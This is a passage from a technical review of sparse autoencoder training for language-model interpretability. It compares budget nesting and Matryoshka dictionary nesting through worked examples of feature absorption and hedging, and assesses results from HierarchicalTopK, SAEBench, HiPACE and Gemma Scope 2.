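| e₁ + e₂ | 1 and 1 | 1.37 and 0.78 | 1.37 and 0.78 |
| e₁ + 2e₂ | 1 and 2 | 0.78 and 2.37 | 1.73 and 1.56 |
| 2e₂ | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 | 0.73 and 1.56 |

Budget nesting raises the activation of whichever latent is already stronger on the input. Dictionary nesting always raises latent 1's activation. In the second row, latent 1 overtakes latent 2 even though the input contains twice as much of e₂. In the last row, latent 1 fires even though e₁ is absent, because it is the only latent in the short prefix that can reconstruct any of the input. Overlap can therefore make an early latent fire more often as well as more strongly.

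These figures assume fixed directions and freely chosen activations. An encoder can compute the dictionary-nested values in this example exactly, because they follow one linear formula for all three inputs. The budget-nested values need a different formula depending on which latent is stronger, so a single matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU can only approximate them.

The effect of any one overlap also shrinks as K grows. With K = 128 and only two active latents, 127 of the 128 errors use both, and the top activation on e₁ + e₂ rises only from 1 to 1.007. Real tokens have many more active latents, though, and the factor i − r in the gradient gives more weight to overlaps with latents far down the ranking, so the combined effect depends on how those overlaps add up.

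### The parent and child again

Concentrating the activation can lead to absorption, as the parent-and-child example shows. In our earlier calculation, budget nesting favoured the absorbed dictionary B over dictionary A, which keeps p and c separate, while dictionary nesting favoured A. Budget nesting favoured B because it penalises activations at low ranks. With K = 2, A's activation of 1 at rank 2 on the "Lily" inputs adds q/2 to the average loss, while B's single activation of √2 at rank 1 adds nothing.

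The dictionaries also differ on all three measures of strength:

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's activation on "Lily" | 1 | 0 |
| Child's activation on "Lily" | 1 | 1.41 |
| Parent's firing rate | 1 | 1 − q |
| Child's firing rate | q | q |
| Parent's average squared activation | 1 | 1 − q |
| Child's average squared activation | q | 2q |

The total squared activation is the same in A and B, but absorption moves some of it from the general latent to the specific one. This raises the highest activation on "Lily" and makes the general latent fire less often.

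A larger K weakens this pressure but doesn't remove it. Suppose p and c are two of many perpendicular concepts on a "Lily" token, all within the budget. Merging them lowers the loss by 1/K, because c no longer takes up a separate rank. The latents below them also move up one rank, which lowers the loss by a further 1/K times the sum of their squared activations. If that sum is 10 and K = 128, merging lowers the loss by 11/128, or about 0.09, on each "Lily" token.

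### HierarchicalTopK: larger activations and lower firing rates

Balagansky and colleagues compared the latents of HierarchicalTopK with those of ordinary autoencoders, all trained with a budget of 128. HierarchicalTopK had more latents with a high mean squared activation, and its latents tended to fire less often.

Balagansky and colleagues suggest that the higher activations may explain the autoencoder's good interpretability scores. They take the lower firing rates as a sign that the loss encourages each latent to rank first when it fires, which would help reconstruction from a single latent. Both explanations are conjectures. One could test the first by checking whether the latents with the highest activations also have the best scores.

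If every token has 128 active latents out of 65,536, the average latent fires on one token in 512, whatever the loss. If many latents fire less often, others must fire more often. Similarly, each token has only one latent of rank 1, so the average latent has that rank on one token in 65,536. Nesting can change how often each latent ranks first, but not this average. Counting how many different latents ever reach rank 1 would test the second conjecture more directly than firing rates do.

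Absorption could produce the same pattern. In dictionary B, the parent fires less often than in A and the child fires more strongly. The measurements don't show whether this happened in HierarchicalTopK, or whether its latents became more selective and still fire wherever they should.

#### Similarity by rank

Balagansky and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the decoder directions of latents that were active together, arranged by rank. The similarity increased towards the lower ranks in ordinary top-K autoencoders but decreased steadily in HierarchicalTopK. They consider the decrease desirable.

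The gradient may explain this. A low-ranked latent trains only on the error left by the higher-ranked ones. If they have already reconstructed most of the input along their own directions, another latent pointing the same way can add little. In plain top-K training, the loss depends only on the final sum, so two similar directions can both contribute to the reconstruction, as (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) did for (3, 1). This explanation is ours, and the measurement alone doesn't confirm it.

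A lower similarity at low ranks doesn't rule out absorption either. On "Lily", dictionary B has only one active latent, so comparing latents that fire together would leave out the overlap between B's two directions. Comparing all pairs in the dictionary, as Bussmann and colleagues did for Matryoshka autoencoders, would include that overlap.

### Matryoshka: early latents fire more often

For dictionary nesting, the clearest measurement is the firing rate at each position. Bussmann and colleagues trained a Matryoshka autoencoder with 36,864 latents and five prefixes. The average number of active latents was 22 in the shortest prefix, then 25, 27, 29 and finally 32 in the full dictionary. From these figures we can work out how often a typical latent in each group fires:

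| Group | Latents in group | Active per token | Average firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,304 | 22 | 1 in 105 tokens |
| 2 | 2,304 | 3 | 1 in 770 |
| 3 | 4,608 | 2 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 4 | 9,216 | 2 | 1 in 4,600 |
| 5 | 18,432 | 3 | 1 in 6,100 |

The first group contains a sixteenth of the dictionary but accounts for more than two thirds of the active latents. Its latents fire almost 60 times as often as those in the last group. The figures for the later groups are rough because the published averages are whole numbers and each of these groups adds only two or three active latents.

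Bussmann and colleagues attribute the early latents' high firing rates to their use in several reconstruction losses. Moving a latent to a later position would increase the total loss because fewer of the reconstructions could use it. This supports their explanation, although the increase depends on how strongly the latent fires as well as how often.

At least two other factors could raise an early latent's firing rate. It may keep firing alongside its children instead of having holes, which is the intended effect of the method. It may also fire on inputs that don't contain its concept, as latent 1 did on 2e₂. The firing rate alone doesn't distinguish these causes or show whether early latents also have larger activations on the tokens where they fire.

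### Activation sizes in the CLIP autoencoder

Zaigrajew and colleagues plotted how often each activation size occurred on the ImageNet validation images, with the counts on a logarithmic scale. The curve for a top-K autoencoder trained with k = 32 had a single bend. The budget-nested autoencoder's curve had two, with a nearly straight stretch between activations of about 5 and 10. The curves for the ReLU autoencoder and a top-K autoencoder trained with k = 256 also had two bends.

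Another plot shows the largest activation on each image. The ReLU autoencoder's maxima show the effect of shrinkage, while those of the top-K and nested autoencoders form a distribution closer to a bell curve.

Following earlier work at Anthropic, Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute the weak activations in the histograms to reconstruction rather than to meaningful concepts. They think the second bend appears because natural images usually contain several concepts rather than one dominant one. They also suspect that a very small budget produces composite latents, which represent combinations of concepts.

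#### Named concepts among the highest activations

To support the last idea, they examined the cases in which an activation exceeded 15 and counted the concepts that had passed their naming test, which compares a latent's direction with CLIP's vectors for common words:

| Autoencoder | Activations above 15 | Named concepts among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K, k = 32 | 113 | 6 | 5% |
| Top-K, k = 64 | 18 | 0 | 0% |
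| Top-K, k = 128 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Top-K, k = 256 | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| Budget nesting, reverse weights | 21 | 8 | 38% |
| Budget nesting, uniform weights | 22 | 7 | 32% |

Images with a named concept were often almost entirely about that concept. Examples from the nested autoencoders include "bread", "clock", "sheep" and "aircraft". This makes sense for latents that contribute a vector more than half as long as a typical input.

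Zaigrajew and colleagues state that top-K autoencoders with k up to 128 have more of these very high activations than the nested ones. The table supports this only for k = 32. At k = 64 and k = 128, the top-K autoencoders have fewer. The named share is lower for all three values of k, as their idea predicts, but apart from k = 32 each share is based on 3 to 22 cases. An unnamed latent also isn't necessarily composite, because a latent can fail the naming test when the word list has no suitable word for it.

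Top-K with k = 256, which has no nesting, has the highest named share. If the pattern is real, it may depend more on allowing many latents to be active than on nesting.

#### Capping the largest activations

Zaigrajew and colleagues worried that the nested autoencoders might also use very large activations to pack several concepts into one latent. They tried replacing each activation z with

s · tanh(z/s)

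which hardly changes small activations and keeps large ones below the limit s. Directions of length 1 can't grow to compensate, so an input that needs a larger contribution along one direction has to use further latents.

In a dictionary of 12,288 latents, this cut the number of dead latents in training from 124 to 66 with reverse weights and from 491 to 172 with uniform weights. The average number of active latents fell slightly in both cases. The fraction of variance unexplained rose from 0.005 to 0.007 with reverse weights and from below 0.001 to 0.001 with uniform weights.

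These results show that the cap makes the autoencoder use more of its dictionary. The cap was introduced to make the capped latents less composite, but the results don't show that it does.

#### Reconstruction from the strongest latents

Another test, progressive recovery, sorts the active latents on each image by activation and reconstructs the input from the strongest one, then the strongest two, and so on. With autoencoders trained at k = 32 or 64, reconstructions improved quickly at first and stopped improving soon after the number of latents used passed k. Reconstructions from ReLU autoencoders kept improving, but were worse when only a few latents were used.

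The nested autoencoder was slightly worse than top-K with k = 32 at the smallest budgets but soon overtook it as the budget grew. A second score measured whether images with similar CLIP vectors also had similar latent activations. On this score, the nested autoencoder beat both the k = 32 and ReLU autoencoders with more than about ten latents. It scored slightly below top-K with k = 256 when many latents were active. On captions, it recovered the inputs better than the k = 256 autoencoder.

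Zaigrajew and colleagues treat progressive recovery as evidence that their autoencoder learns a hierarchy of features, from coarse concepts to fine details. The test shows that the strongest latents reconstruct more of the input, but it doesn't show what those latents represent. An absorbed "Lily" latent would do very well on this test because it reconstructs "Lily" by itself.

The weaker result at the smallest budgets is consistent with the training loss, which had no term for reconstruction from fewer than 64 latents.

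### Does budget nesting cause absorption?

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* comes closest to measuring absorption under budget nesting. It compared budget nesting, dictionary nesting, plain top-K and three other designs on image vectors. Each autoencoder had about 6,144 latents, with 64 active at evaluation.

The comparison needed a list of parents and children, which most of these autoencoders don't provide. The researchers linked two latents if the parent was active in at least 90% of the cases where the child was, giving more weight to cases where the child fired strongly. They then removed small isolated groups, latents with very many children, and redundant links. For CLIP, averaged over three training runs, the results were:

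| | Top-K | Dictionary nesting | Budget nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents with a parent or child | 2,120 | 1,012 | 3,341 |
| Latents with children | 225 | 99 | 1,372 |
| Average number of children | 13.4 | 17.0 | 4.5 |
| Latents at depth 3 or more | 80 | 2 | 1,147 |
| Fraction of variance unexplained | 0.110 | 0.107 | 0.112 |

Budget nesting produced the largest and deepest hierarchy. In one example, a "birds" latent had a "chicken" child, which had children for roosters, hens and eggs. Budget nesting also generally scored higher than dictionary nesting on the measures of how parents and children fire together. The trends were similar for vectors from two other image encoders.

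This seems to contradict our parent-and-child arithmetic, but the budgets were very different. The autoencoder used eight budgets from 64 to 6,144, with weights falling from 8 to 1. Adding up the weights of the loss terms that include each rank gives:

| Rank | Combined weight |
|---|---|
| 1 to 64 | 36 |
| 65 to 128 | 28 |
| 129 to 256 | 21 |
| 257 to 512 | 15 |
| 513 to 1,024 | 10 |
| 1,025 to 2,048 | 6 |
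| 2,049 to 4,096 | 3 |
| 4,097 to 6,144 | 1 |

The 64 highest-ranked latents have equal weight, so moving activation from rank 2 to rank 1 does not lower the loss. Merging a parent with its child lowers the loss only if it moves another latent across one of the boundaries, for example from rank 65 to rank 64.

In the idealised case with perpendicular directions, merging under plain top-K with k = 64 reduces the loss by the squared activation at rank 65. Under the nested loss, after dividing by the total weight, the reduction is a weighted average of the squared activations at ranks 65, 129, 257 and so on, which is smaller. Absorption should therefore be lower than under plain top-K for these budgets, and higher only when the loss includes very small ones. The result is consistent with this prediction but doesn't test the small budgets in HierarchicalTopK.

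#### What the graph leaves out

The 90% rule also makes the graph poorly suited to detecting complete absorption. If the parent never fires on "Lily", the two latents have no link, so the pair drops out of the comparison instead of lowering the score. The size of the graph is therefore more informative about complete absorption than the scores of the remaining pairs. But a small graph can have other causes, such as a dictionary with few specific latents, and the dictionary-nested autoencoder was found to have learned mostly abstract ones.

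For the remaining pairs, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* describes a "soft" form of absorption, in which both latents fire but the parent tends to be weaker when the child is stronger. This still occurred with both kinds of nesting.

The parent-and-child example shows how this can happen. Suppose the input is p + sc, where the strength s of the child feature varies. Suppose also that the child latent has partly absorbed the parent, so its direction is c + 0.5p before rescaling. The parent latent's activation is then 1 − 0.5s, which falls from 0.75 at s = 0.5 to 0.25 at s = 1.5, although the amount of p in the input is always 1.

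One measure counts how often the parent's activation is at least as high as the child's. A low value doesn't prove absorption, because in dictionary A the child's activation is s, which can exceed 1 without anything being wrong. In a similar example from the paper, a model may be more certain that an image contains an egg than that it is a chicken's egg. A negative correlation between the two activations is better evidence, if there is no reason for the features themselves to vary in opposite directions.

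#### A hint from matching pursuit

Matching pursuit autoencoders provide indirect evidence about small budgets. They select latents one at a time, picking each one to reconstruct as much as possible of what the previous ones missed. Like nesting budgets from 1 to K, this favours latents that reconstruct much of the input on their own.

*Tree SAE* (2026) found that matching pursuit autoencoders had significantly more absorption and splitting than top-K autoencoders, and that their latents shared more information. Matryoshka autoencoders with nested dictionaries did better than top-K on all of these measures. In the image comparison, the matching pursuit autoencoder had the lowest reconstruction error on CLIP, with 0.061 of the variance unexplained, but its parent-child graph was empty. *Tree SAE* suggests that matching pursuit's step-by-step procedure makes similar latents less likely to fire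 together.

We would expect this pattern if rewarding good reconstructions from very few latents encourages absorption. But matching pursuit autoencoders also use a different encoding procedure, and their loss isn't nested. A direct test would measure absorption in HierarchicalTopK and top-K autoencoders trained on the same data, then repeat the measurement with the smallest budgets removed from the nested loss.

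## Where Matryoshka training fails, and independent tests of it

Dictionary nesting discourages absorption because the short prefixes have to reconstruct every input without the later latents. But a short prefix is a very narrow autoencoder, and narrow autoencoders tend to learn directions that mix several features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Feature Hedging* that Matryoshka training therefore reduces absorption but increases this mixing.

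### A latent that leans towards its child

Feature hedging can occur when two features are correlated and only one has a latent. In the parent-and-child example, suppose "Lily" makes up 20% of inputs, the prefix contains one latent, and the latent's activation is the input's component along the latent's direction. A latent that points along p then has an average error of 0.20, all of it from the "Lily" inputs.

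Now turn the latent by an angle θ from p towards c. The error on the other names rises from 0 to sin²θ, and the error on "Lily" falls from 1 to 1 − sin 2θ. The average is

0.8 sin²θ + 0.2(1 − sin 2θ)

As with the tilt caused by too small a budget, a small enough tilt always reduces the error. The error is lowest, at about 0.153, when tan 2θ = 2q/(1 − q) = 0.5, which is a tilt of 13.3°. The prefix loss that discourages absorption therefore also rewards a mixed direction.

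The full dictionary's error pulls the other way. Suppose the second latent points along c and k = 2:

| Tilt of the parent latent | Prefix error | Full error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 6.4° | 0.166 | 0.012 | 0.178 |
| 13.3° | 0.153 | 0.048 | 0.201 |

Most of the error in the full reconstruction comes from the other female names. The tilted latent adds some c to them, and the child latent can't subtract it because activations are never negative. The direction that best balances the full and prefix losses, p + 0.11c from the earlier example, has about half the tilt that would minimize the prefix loss alone.

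In this example, hedging does much less damage than absorption. At 6.4°, the parent latent has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with p and fires on every female name, whereas the parent in dictionary B misses a fifth of them. The overlap between the two latents is 0.11, compared with 0.71 in dictionary B. Bussmann and colleagues likewise found that Matryoshka latents overlap less than others. However, a real parent can have many children, and its latent can lean towards all of them at once.

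### Evidence for hedging

Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a single latent on synthetic data. The parent occurred on a quarter of the inputs, and the child on a fifth of those. The latent contained about a quarter as much of the child's direction as of the parent's. This is close to the ratio we calculated, tan 13.3° = 0.24, although their autoencoder also included learned offsets.

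A stronger L1 penalty did not help, because leaning towards a feature that occurs only with the parent doesn't make the latent fire more often. Other relationships between the two features gave different results:

- If the second feature was more common alongside the first but could also occur alone, the latent mixed them under a weak penalty but not under a strong one.
- If the second feature was less common alongside the first, the latent acquired a negative amount of it, whatever the penalty.
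- If the features were independent, the latent was correct, but the decoder offset took on the missing feature's average value.

With a second latent, the autoencoder recovered both directions in the first two cases. For a strict parent and child, a second latent leads to absorption instead. Hedging tilts a latent's encoder row and decoder direction in the same way, while absorption changes the parent's encoder row but not its decoder direction.

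Chanin and colleagues used this difference to look for hedging in autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, then continued training both the original and the enlarged version on the same 250 million tokens. If the old latents had been hedging, the new latents should learn the features that had been mixed into the old ones, and the old decoder directions should change along the new latents' directions. The "hedging degree" is the average size of this change, minus the change along 64 random directions.

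The hedging degree was much higher in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, and it was still above zero at 65,536. L0 had a smaller effect than width. The measure may understate hedging in wide dictionaries, because adding 64 latents enlarges a 128-latent dictionary by half but a 65,536-latent dictionary by only about 0.1%. Random directions are also a lenient baseline, because ordinary training noise may favour the same high-variance directions that new latents learn.

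In one example, the researchers added one latent to an 8,192-latent autoencoder, and it came to fire on stylesheet files in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets. Before the addition, the old latent had apparently included part of the stylesheet feature, the one that most often occurs with "rel".

These measurements come from ordinary autoencoders, but they matter for Matryoshka training because its first prefixes often have between 128 and 2,048 latents, the range where hedging was worst. A prefix differs slightly from a separate narrow autoencoder, however, because its latents also train on the longer prefixes' errors. This extra training halved the tilt in our example.

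### Giving the short prefixes less weight

Chanin and colleagues propose multiplying each prefix's error by its own weight β_m:

L = Σ_{m in M} β_m ‖x − x̂_m‖² + α L_aux

Setting every weight to 1 gives the standard Matryoshka loss, and setting all but the last to 0 gives an ordinary autoencoder.

In the parent-and-child example, let the full dictionary have weight 1 and the one-latent prefix weight β. A smaller β reduces the best tilt but also the penalty on absorption. Suppose other concepts push c out of the budget on a share s of the "Lily" inputs. Ignoring the tilt, the loss is βq + qs for the readable dictionary A and 2βq for the absorbed dictionary B, so A has the lower loss only if s is below β.

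| β | Best tilt | A has the lower loss if s is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4° | 100% |
| 0.5 | 4.2° | 50% |
| 0.25 | 2.4° | 25% |
| 0 | 0° | 0% |

In the researchers' own synthetic test, a parent feature occurred on 25% of inputs, and each of its three children occurred on 15% of the inputs containing the parent. Training started from the correct dictionary. With a very large β, the parent's encoder row gained a positive amount of each child, and with β = 0 it gained a negative amount. At β = 0.25, the two effects almost cancelled.

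No single weight can do this for every child. When the three children occurred on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, the best weight was about 0.17. That weight still left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging towards the most common one. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, but they did not try it.

They also trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents, using ten random seeds per setting. Each prefix's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger prefix's weight. A multiple of 0.75, giving weights of 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1, did better than both equal weights and no nesting on single-latent classification, splitting and targeted probe perturbation. It also kept absorption low.

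Spurious correlation removal was the exception, as it improved with higher weights on the short prefixes. The researchers can't explain this, since the test should measure much the same thing as targeted probe perturbation. The result agrees with the weighting test by Bussmann and colleagues, in which giving the early groups less weight also made this score worse. Their alternative gave each group roughly half the weight of the next, a steeper discount than 0.75. The evidence supports modestly reducing the weights on short prefixes rather than returning to ordinary training.

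### SAEBench's comparison of seven designs

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *SAEBench* that Matryoshka autoencoders do well on tests that detect or remove concepts, which suggests that hedging does not cancel the benefit of reduced absorption. They scored more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight measures, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000.

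At L0 values between 40 and 200, Matryoshka was best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, single-latent classification, spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation and RAVEL. RAVEL tests whether changing some latents alters one fact without disturbing others. For example, researchers try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language.

As in the Matryoshka paper, the other designs tended to get worse at separating concepts as their dictionaries grew. Karvonen and colleagues had switched off a fixed number of latents, which is a smaller share of a larger dictionary, so they tested whether this alone explained the decline. The decline persisted when they varied the number. They suspect that feature splitting or absorption causes it.

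Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka was often no better than the other designs. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right that the correct L0 for this layer of Gemma-2-2B is between 200 and 250, Matryoshka's clearest lead would be among autoencoders whose L0 is too low. The lead may shrink because a higher L0 weakens the pressure towards absorption, so nesting has less to correct. Karvonen and colleagues did find less absorption at higher L0.

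Matryoshka SAEs lost their lead in spurious correlation removal on Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model. The researchers say that such a small model represents professions and demographic groups too weakly for the test to work. That is plausible, but it also means the favourable results come mainly from one layer of one model.

SAEBench is only partly independent as a test of Matryoshka training, because Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda co-wrote both SAEBench and the Matryoshka paper. But SAEBench was also co-written by Chanin, who identified hedging and later audited the suite. The 30–40% differences in absorption and spurious correlation removal are less likely to be noise than the small differences in single-latent classification.

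### HiPACE: when does one direction replace several?

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) at Hubei University, who had no part in the original work, tried to predict when absorption happens. In *HiPACE*, they consider a parent feature such as "fruit", with "apple", "banana" and "pear" as children. Each child's direction is the parent's direction plus a component of length ρ specific to that child. These components are perpendicular to the parent and to one another. An input is the sum of the directions of the h children present, and each active latent adds a penalty of λ.

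The theory compares two dictionaries. One has a latent for each child, makes no error and pays hλ. The other has only the parent, pays λ once and misses every child's own part, for an error of hρ². The costs are equal at

λ = ρ²h / (h − 1)

Above this price, the parent alone is cheaper. With ρ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two children and 0.375 for three.

"Absorption" here means that a general direction replaces the specific ones, which is almost the reverse of its usual meaning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the difference. The "Lily" example has only one child at a time, and the formula gives no threshold for h = 1.

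#### How well the predictions match

The paper reports that the predicted threshold was within 15% of the observed one in all 30 synthetic settings, and the largest error was about 5%. But the observed threshold was just the point where the losses of the two given dictionaries, computed on random inputs, crossed, so this check confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that training finds the dictionary with the lower loss.

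Trained top-K autoencoders are a better test, and they switched within one step of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which all had 16 children, the autoencoders kept the parent alongside latents for the children's own parts. The main formula leaves out this mixture.

For real text, Zhang and colleagues preregistered the prediction that word families with higher estimated thresholds would show less absorption, with a correlation of −0.6 or lower across 50 families in Pythia-160M. The correlation was +0.41, so the prediction failed. Two further runs, one on a larger Pythia model, gave +0.12 and +0.49. They traced much of this to family size, which affected their absorption measure by chance.

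They then developed a different measure, the gap between how well the dictionary's directions match the parent and how well they match the children. After choosing it on one set of families, they tested it unchanged on new ones and found correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. None of 500 random regroupings of the children produced correlations as strong.

The test on new families is evidence that the result did not come only from searching for a measure that gave a good number. But the measure differs between the two layers, and the layer 6 version did not clearly differ from random groupings at layer 11. The threshold and the gap are also computed from the same word vectors, so some of the correlation could reflect how tightly a family clusters in the language model, regardless of what the autoencoder learned. Repeating the test with an untrained dictionary would help check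 this.

#### The prediction for Matryoshka

If the first latent of a Matryoshka autoencoder points along the parent, each latent added for a child's own part adds λ to the loss and removes an error of ρ², so the threshold for λ falls to ρ². With two children and ρ = 0.5, it drops from 0.5 to 0.25. By this definition, nesting makes the loss of specific detail more likely. This is consistent with the benchmark results, which measure gaps in general latents.

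The evidence for the shift is thin. Zhang and colleagues say that synthetic tests confirm it, but in Pythia the Matryoshka version only weakened the correlation that had the wrong sign. The derivation also assumes that the first latent points exactly along the parent, but by our calculation the best single direction for their data is the average of all the children. This direction is still a form of hedging, since it is tilted 14° from the parent when there are four children and ρ = 0.5.

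They rule out hedging as an explanation of their results because the encoder rows and decoder directions in Pythia's autoencoder were well aligned, with a median cosine similarity of 0.94. But hedging tilts both in the same way, so they can be well aligned even when hedging occurs.

### Which latents survive retraining?

Low absorption is less useful if each training run produces different latents. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to extract a reusable core by repeating this cycle:

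1. Train a Matryoshka autoencoder in which every prefix includes the current core.
2. For each latent in the shortest prefix, multiply its activation on a token by the slope of the language model's prediction loss along the latent's decoder direction. The size of this product estimates how much the latent matters to the prediction.
3. Take the 99th percentile of these values over many tokens as the latent's score.
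4. Keep the highest-scoring latents until they account for 90% of the total score.
5. Copy their encoder rows into a new autoencoder, freeze them, and start everything else from random values.

With scores of 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, for example, step 4 would keep the first three latents.

The researchers ran seven distillation cycles on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents and k = 320, starting from a core chosen from one of SAEBench's Matryoshka autoencoders. The last two cores shared 197 latents. When they trained with 197 random encoder rows instead, the activity of the random latents fell towards zero, while the distilled latents stayed in use.

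This shows that the 197 encoder rows remain useful after retraining, but not that separate runs would learn them, because the rows were already present and frozen when the last cycle began. The scoring rule also favours common concepts. If a latent fires on fewer than 1% of the sampled tokens, its 99th percentile is zero, so it can't enter the core. Gerasimov and colleagues had found that frequent latents were more stable even in ordinary top-K autoencoders.

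How many latents recurred between cycles depended heavily on the budget, k. In shorter trials, few recurred at k = 20 to 80, many did at 160 and 320, and training collapsed at 640. Most published Matryoshka results use budgets near the lower end of this range. Nesting alone evidently doesn't determine which latents appear, although Wang and colleagues found the fixed-prefix version of nesting more stable overall than their ordered autoencoder.

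New autoencoders built around the core matched or improved on standard Matryoshka ones on several SAEBench measures, especially absorption and RAVEL, but their automatic interpretability scores dropped sharply at the smallest budgets. The main version had an advantage because its core latents did not count towards the budget, but a version that counted them showed similar trends.

### Adoption in Gemma Scope 2

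Large public releases still use dictionary nesting despite these doubts. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2, a collection of autoencoders and related tools for the Gemma 3 language models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes autoencoders for every layer of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with dictionaries of up to a million latents. These autoencoders use JumpReLU with Matryoshka training, whereas most of the experiments above used BatchTopK.

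The team chose the nested loss because earlier work had found that it reduces absorption. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page says more broadly that the loss helps autoencoders find useful concepts and resolves flaws. Nesting also helped McDougall and colleagues build models that span several layers. They took a prefix of latents from each single-layer autoencoder as a starting point, skipping any that closely matched a latent already chosen from an earlier layer.

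The adoption adds little independent evidence, because Nanda worked on both projects and the technical paper does not compare autoencoders with and without nesting. The paper lists as an open problem whether Matryoshka autoencoders help with feature splitting.
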